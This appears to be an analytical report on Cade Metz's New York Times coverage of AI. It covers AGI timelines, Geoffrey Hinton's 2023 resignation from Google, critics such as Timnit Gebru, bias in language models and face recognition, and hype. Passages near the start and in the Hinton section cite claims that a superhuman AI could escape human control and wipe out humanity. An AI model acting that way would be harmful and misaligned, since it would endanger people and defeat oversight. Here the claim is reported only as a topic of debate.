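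Readers need to know the claim before they can judge it. Aaronson states it in one sentence: unless its makers take extreme care to align its values with human ones, a superhuman AI might wipe people out as a by-product of pursuing something else, much as people wiped out the woolly mammoth. Readers can then ask whether anyone can build such a system, whether training reliably gives it the goals its makers intend, and whether people could stop it if training failed. Sympathetic readers find some of these steps weaker than others. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the book most convincing when it argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and says its other assumptions needed a much fuller defense. Readers also need to know how extreme the conclusion is. MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome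 if governments don't halt development.

A news article can't settle any of this, but it has room for two sentences of argument and one of dissent. Religion News Service included both in its report on the December 2025 solstice, alongside plenty of description of fairy lights and singing. The report says Yudkowsky expects companies to lose control of superintelligent AI by default, and it quotes a choir director who is less sure but finds the idea plausible.

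### How near did he think AGI was?

The "faith" in Metz's audio commentary was the belief that AGI would come soon. The Times had already argued against that belief in a May 2025 article that Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes at length. Slashdot credits only the newspaper, but Metz apparently wrote the article, and both it and his commentary use the phrase "no hard evidence".

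It argued that AGI would need a new idea beyond neural networks that find patterns in data, and that the industry would then need years to develop it. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said that current systems merely predict the next word or pixel. In a survey by an academic society for AI, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that today's methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. The article conceded that AI was steadily improving at mathematics and programming, but said that tests of these skills cover only a small part of what people do. It said that machines struggle with the unexpected and typically repeat or enhance what they have already seen. It attributed predictions of imminent AGI to statistical extrapolation and "wishful thinking".

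Not everyone at the Times shared this view. Ezra Klein called AGI more or less imminent on his podcast, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein was too certain. Most replies to the May article came from Slashdot readers. Some complained that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine passes a test. Another sided with the sceptics, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which the best models scored about 4% and a human panel 100%.

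Some results from 2026 have counted against parts of the argument, and Metz reported several of them himself. In January, in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*, he reported that AI systems had solved one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He asked whether they had done something brilliant or repeated what brilliant people had done before. The mathematician Terence Tao compared the system to a clever student who had memorised everything without deep understanding. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz called this another clear sign that AI was "fundamentally changing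 the upper reaches of mathematics". He also reported that OpenAI's researchers had carried ideas between teams of agents, and that other mathematicians had been exploring similar research.

After this, it is hard to maintain that machines typically repeat or enhance what they have seen, at least in mathematics. They have also improved at handling the unexpected. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps.

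This progress also didn't depend on the missing idea. Metz credits much of it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which methods lead to right answers. By his account, companies began applying the technique to these systems around the middle of 2024, almost a year before the May article. Extrapolating the mathematics scores would have been a better guide to the next 16 months than the article was.

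It is harder to say whether the headline prediction was wrong, because people don't agree on what would count as AGI. According to AGI Society, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, but neither defined it. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it left the technical literature. The May article's warning that identifying AGI was a matter of opinion has held up well.

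Metz states his doubt more carefully in his September report. He wrote that reinforcement learning suits mathematics because a system can find out whether its answer is right, but that it is difficult to perfect in creative writing, philosophy and ethics, where people can't easily define a right answer. That gives readers a reason to expect uneven progress, and they can check that expectation against the next few years of results.

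## How far did the Hinton story shape views of AI risk, and whom did it pass over?

On 1 May 2023, Metz reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, then 75, had worked there part-time for a decade and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* cites Metz and credits the Times with breaking the news.

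Other outlets retold the story within hours. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) led with Hinton's regret about his life's work, which he eased with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Hinton feared that fake text and pictures would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, that bad actors would misuse the technology, and that it would take over more of people's work than the drudgery. He didn't think companies should scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* adds that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so.

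Neither report mentions human extinction. People who first learned of the story from them would have worried mainly about fakes, jobs and the speed of progress, although many now remember it as the moment when a founder of the field endorsed the fear of existential risk. Hinton did change his mind. According to CNN, he said in a 2021 speech that robots taking over was "a very long way off" and that autonomous weapons frightened him much more.

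### Hinton's correction

Hinton objected the same day to how the article presented his reason for leaving Google. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly".

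The article itself included some of Hinton's praise for Google, which he called a "proper steward" of the technology, according to Prakash. Neither Prakash nor CNN quotes Metz saying that Hinton left to attack the company, and Hinton wrote only that Metz "implies" it. The two accounts of his departure are also similar, since a man who no longer wants to consider how his words affect Google presumably expects some of them to hurt it. But Hinton had a fair reason to care about the difference, because the version he objected to makes him sound like an employee with a grievance rather than a scientist worried about a technology.

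Hinton's complaint resembles Scott Alexander's because both men objected more to what Metz implied than to what he stated. Metz looks better this time because he printed the remark that counts against the implication, whereas he had left the basic income out of the Slate Star Codex article. The correction also spread almost as fast as the story. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included it near the top the next day, and TechPowerUp reported that Hinton told the BBC he had "some good things" to say about Google.

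### How much did the story change?

The strongest claim for the article's influence comes from Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), a feature mostly about other people. The feature notes that the story made the front page of the Times on 2 May and says it "accelerated the trend" of powerful men in the industry speaking out against their own technology. On 30 May, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The magazine doesn't report that the article persuaded any of them, so its evidence is that the statement came after the article.

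The word "accelerated" also implies that the trend already existed, and it did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* described sounding the alarm about AI as a popular pastime by then, taken up by people as different as Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger. In March, two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4, prominent technologists had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Hinton didn't sign it, but that month, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that computers might soon have ideas for improving themselves. His message in May was much the same. The new elements were his decision to resign and the editors' decision to put the story on the front page.

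Studies of news volume point to ChatGPT as the larger cause. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published within six months before or after the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the role AI played in each sentence, for instance as the subject of a warning. Attention rose tenfold after the launch, and writers linked AI more closely with danger and gave more room to experts and political leaders. Much of the rise came early. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) shows headlines about ChatGPT and AI increasing from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023, more than two months before Hinton resigned.

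These figures can't rule out an effect from Metz's article. Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting data on 31 May 2023, so only the last month of their data comes after the article, and they left out the Times because of its paywall. The figures do show that AI coverage was already booming when he published it.

An experiment gives a better idea of how reading a warning can change someone's opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. One group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with the data about 147,000 times more likely if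 opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether the readings changed views about whether people might lose control of AI, the claim at the centre of existential risk.

Newspaper readers would probably change their views less than the participants, who were paid to read several pages, had to pass a comprehension test and answered straight afterwards. Most people skim an article and forget it. Still, the result makes it plausible that a front-page warning in the Times, repeated around the world, lowered the public's opinion of AI at least for a while.

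How much of that would have happened without Metz? Probably most of it. Hinton was ready to talk, announced his reasons on Twitter and spoke to the BBC, so the news would have come out within days. One commenter on a LessWrong thread, *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, wrote that he had suddenly become the "most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk". That credibility came from his research. (Another commenter mentioned Metz, but only to remind people that he had written the article about Scott Alexander.)

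Metz did supply the words in which people first heard the story. Prakash and CNN both repeat Hinton's "normal excuse" quotation, and CNN and TechPowerUp both reprint the passage about 30 to 50 years. Because the interview was exclusive, later reporters all had the same few quotations, and Metz's selection from a long conversation was, for a day or two, most of what the world knew about Hinton's views. This gave Metz influence over what was emphasized, though much less influence than Hinton had.

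Metz's steady output may matter more than any one scoop. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) analysed 3,098 articles, and Ryazanov and colleagues report that Metz wrote more than 200 of them, or about one in 15. The sample overstates his share of AI coverage because it came from only four outlets, the Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and he had worked for two of them. The count also doesn't measure what readers believed afterwards. But regular readers of those outlets have for years learned about AI through his choice of people and subjects.

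### The people who had warned earlier

AI-ethics critics, researchers who put present harms first, mostly don't dispute that Hinton's resignation was news, but they ask why his warning got so much more attention than theirs. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with six other researchers about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Startup Daily lists the paper's four concerns as environmental impact, built-in bias, systems designed purely to serve business needs, and mass misinformation. Misinformation was also one of Hinton's main worries in the Times more than two years later.

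As an example of the bias, Rolling Stone India reports that when researchers asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue "the man worked as", it described him as a car salesman, whereas it described the woman as a prostitute. The magazine also describes workers in Kenya who screened traumatic material to train ChatGPT, some for as little as $1.32 an hour.

Google wanted its employees' names taken off the paper, and Gebru soon lost her job. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Hinton told the magazine that he had no dealings with her at Google and stayed silent because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case. That reason is understandable, but it also helps explain why people who had defended her were unimpressed when he spoke up about AI.

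Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face was blunter about Hinton's resignation. In a tweet that CCStartup reproduces, she said others took it to mean that AI was so dangerous that even its pioneers were quitting, but she saw people who "have caused the problem" jumping ship. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired after she defended Gebru, replied that the best-qualified researchers are silenced for the sake of short-term profit. Some reporters immediately connected Hinton with Gebru and Mitchell. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer in artificial intelligence, resigns from Google* placed all three in a "growing chorus of critics".

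Metz's attitude to industry figures who warn about AI is similar to Luccioni's. At Wharton, he called it a "brain-stretching paradox" that many of the people who warn the loudest about AI's dangers are also building it the most aggressively, and he attributed their reasoning partly to ambition and ego.

Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. When Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by this, he said he did, and added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. The magazine replied that he was more worried about his hypothetical than about the present.

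Hinton and his critics disagree partly because he focuses on how bad each outcome would be, while they focus on how certain it is. Extinction is obviously worse than a biased hiring tool, but wrongful arrests have already happened. Ranking the dangers also requires estimating how likely the catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree about that. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team, offers another explanation, that people rich, white or male enough to escape ordinary injustice look for bigger threats. She may be right about some of them, but we still wouldn't know whether the threat is real.

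In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that attention to extinction takes attention away from everything else. The limited evidence from Sweden doesn't fit this well. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that after January 2023 articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks rose more modestly. Sweden is only one country, and its press might have covered short-term risks even more without the fear of extinction, but that fear clearly didn't keep them out of the news.

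### Metz's own articles on bias

Metz's own articles refute any charge that he neglected the ethics researchers. *We Teach A.I. Systems Everything, Including Our Biases* (Metz, 2019) examined BERT, a language model that Google was already using to help run its search engine. The computer scientist Robert Munro had given BERT 100 English words, including "jewelry", "baby" and "money", and it associated all of them except "mom" more with men than with women. Munro also found that language services from Google and Amazon recognised "his" as a pronoun but not "hers". Metz quoted the linguist Emily Bender, later one of Gebru's co-authors, saying that even the builders of such systems didn't understand their behaviour.

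*Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021), adapted from *Genius Makers*, went much further. It opens with Gebru counting six other Black people at a conference of more than 5,500. A few paragraphs later, Metz quotes her saying that she worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers, not about "machines taking over the world". So Metz had published the critics' central argument in the Times two years before he published Hinton's.

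Metz also explained their research. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The services were wrong about 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women the error rate was about 21 percent for Microsoft's and 35 percent for IBM's. With Deborah Raji, she then found that Amazon's service mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time. Amazon attacked the study, then in 2020 barred the police from using the service for at least a year. Metz made his own view plain and, as in *Genius Makers*, partly blamed the make-up of the industry's workforce.

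Metz had enough access at Google that its public relations staff arranged his first long talk with Mitchell in 2018, after he told them about the book. The company was happy to publicize its critic then, but it removed her less than a month before the article appeared.

The complaint about prominence is stronger. In print, the 2019 article led the business section and the 2021 one ran on page 5 of the Sunday business section, while the Hinton story ran on the front page. Editors decide placement, and they had some reason for this choice, since a famous man's resignation is an event, unlike a pattern of bias. But Gebru's dismissal was also an event, and Metz's long article about it came out three months later, the day before his book.

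### The list of twelve men

The Times gave its critics a better example in December 2023, when it published "Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement", a list of twelve people, none of them women. According to VentureBeat, they were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Reid Hoffman, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella, Larry Page, Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg. Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI* also criticised the omission of women.

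Metz didn't write the "Who's Who" list. A petition against it, *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List*, gives the byline as J. Edward Moreno. But the list accompanied a series that Metz co-wrote. In *The Race to Dominate A.I.*, Weise and Metz (2023) told newsletter readers they had published the series that week with Mike Isaac and Nico Grant. All four share the byline of *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which begins at Musk's 44th birthday party, with Page among the guests. A blog's copy of the web version, *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), shows the list beside the headline.

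The twelve names make sense for a story about rich men falling out, but not as a guide to who was behind modern AI. VentureBeat's writer was most struck by the absence of Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that made possible the 2012 breakthrough at the centre of Metz's book. Li has a far better claim to a place on the list than Thiel. Nothing shows that Metz chose the names, and he shouldn't be blamed for them, but he does share responsibility for framing the recent history of AI as a quarrel among founders and investors.

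### The hype sceptics' checklist

Hype sceptics, who think that companies and the press overstate what AI can do, have also directed more criticism at the Times than at Metz. Bender, Gebru and Gary Marcus seem to have published little criticism of him by name. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Gebru complains that "the same news orgs" hype AI in every boom without consulting their own archives. Bender's long rebuttal of the Times was about a magazine article by another writer.

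The most detailed criticism comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), whose *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* draws on more than 50 articles from five outlets. Their main example is a 2019 Times feature, by a reporter other than Metz, about Bakpax, homework-grading software that shut down in 2022. They counted 19 problems in the article, including that nearly all its sources spoke for companies.

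None of the examples in Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist is by Metz. His 2019 article on BERT is a reasonable test case, but the verdicts here are this report's, not theirs.

The article does badly on comparisons with human intelligence. Metz writes that BERT could pick up biases "in the way a child mimics the bad behavior of his parents", and that it "comes to understand" how people put words together. He also explains that BERT learns to fill in missing words, so a careful reader can discount the metaphor. The metaphor may not do much harm anyway. In the main part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave people descriptions of AI with and without language that made it sound human, and the wording made little or no immediate difference to participants' opinions. The researchers couldn't rule out a gradual effect from years of such articles.

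Metz's article gives mixed evidence of what Kapoor and Narayanan call the fallacy of inscrutability. Metz says that these systems are "too complex for anyone to predict", and Kapoor and Narayanan warn in their checklist that such language lets developers escape blame for their choices. But he holds Google and Amazon responsible for faults that an outsider found with simple tests, and says that companies are slow to notice even obvious bias. His supporting quotation also comes from Bender, whose work Kapoor and Narayanan cite repeatedly.

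Metz is strongest in his handling of company sources. He prints statements from Google and Amazon but relies on Munro, Bender and a Carnegie Mellon University paper for the argument against them. He is less careful with Primer, a start-up that builds products with BERT. He quotes its director of science saying that BERT "completely changed everything", and ends with its chief executive's prediction that auditing algorithms will become a billion-dollar industry.

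The tone of coverage depends a good deal on its sources. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that coverage was mostly cautious, but more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, also describes reporting in the Times and two foreign newspapers between 2020 and 2023 as more critical than people had assumed. Metz's reports on new products would be a harder test of whether he mentions limitations than an article about bias.
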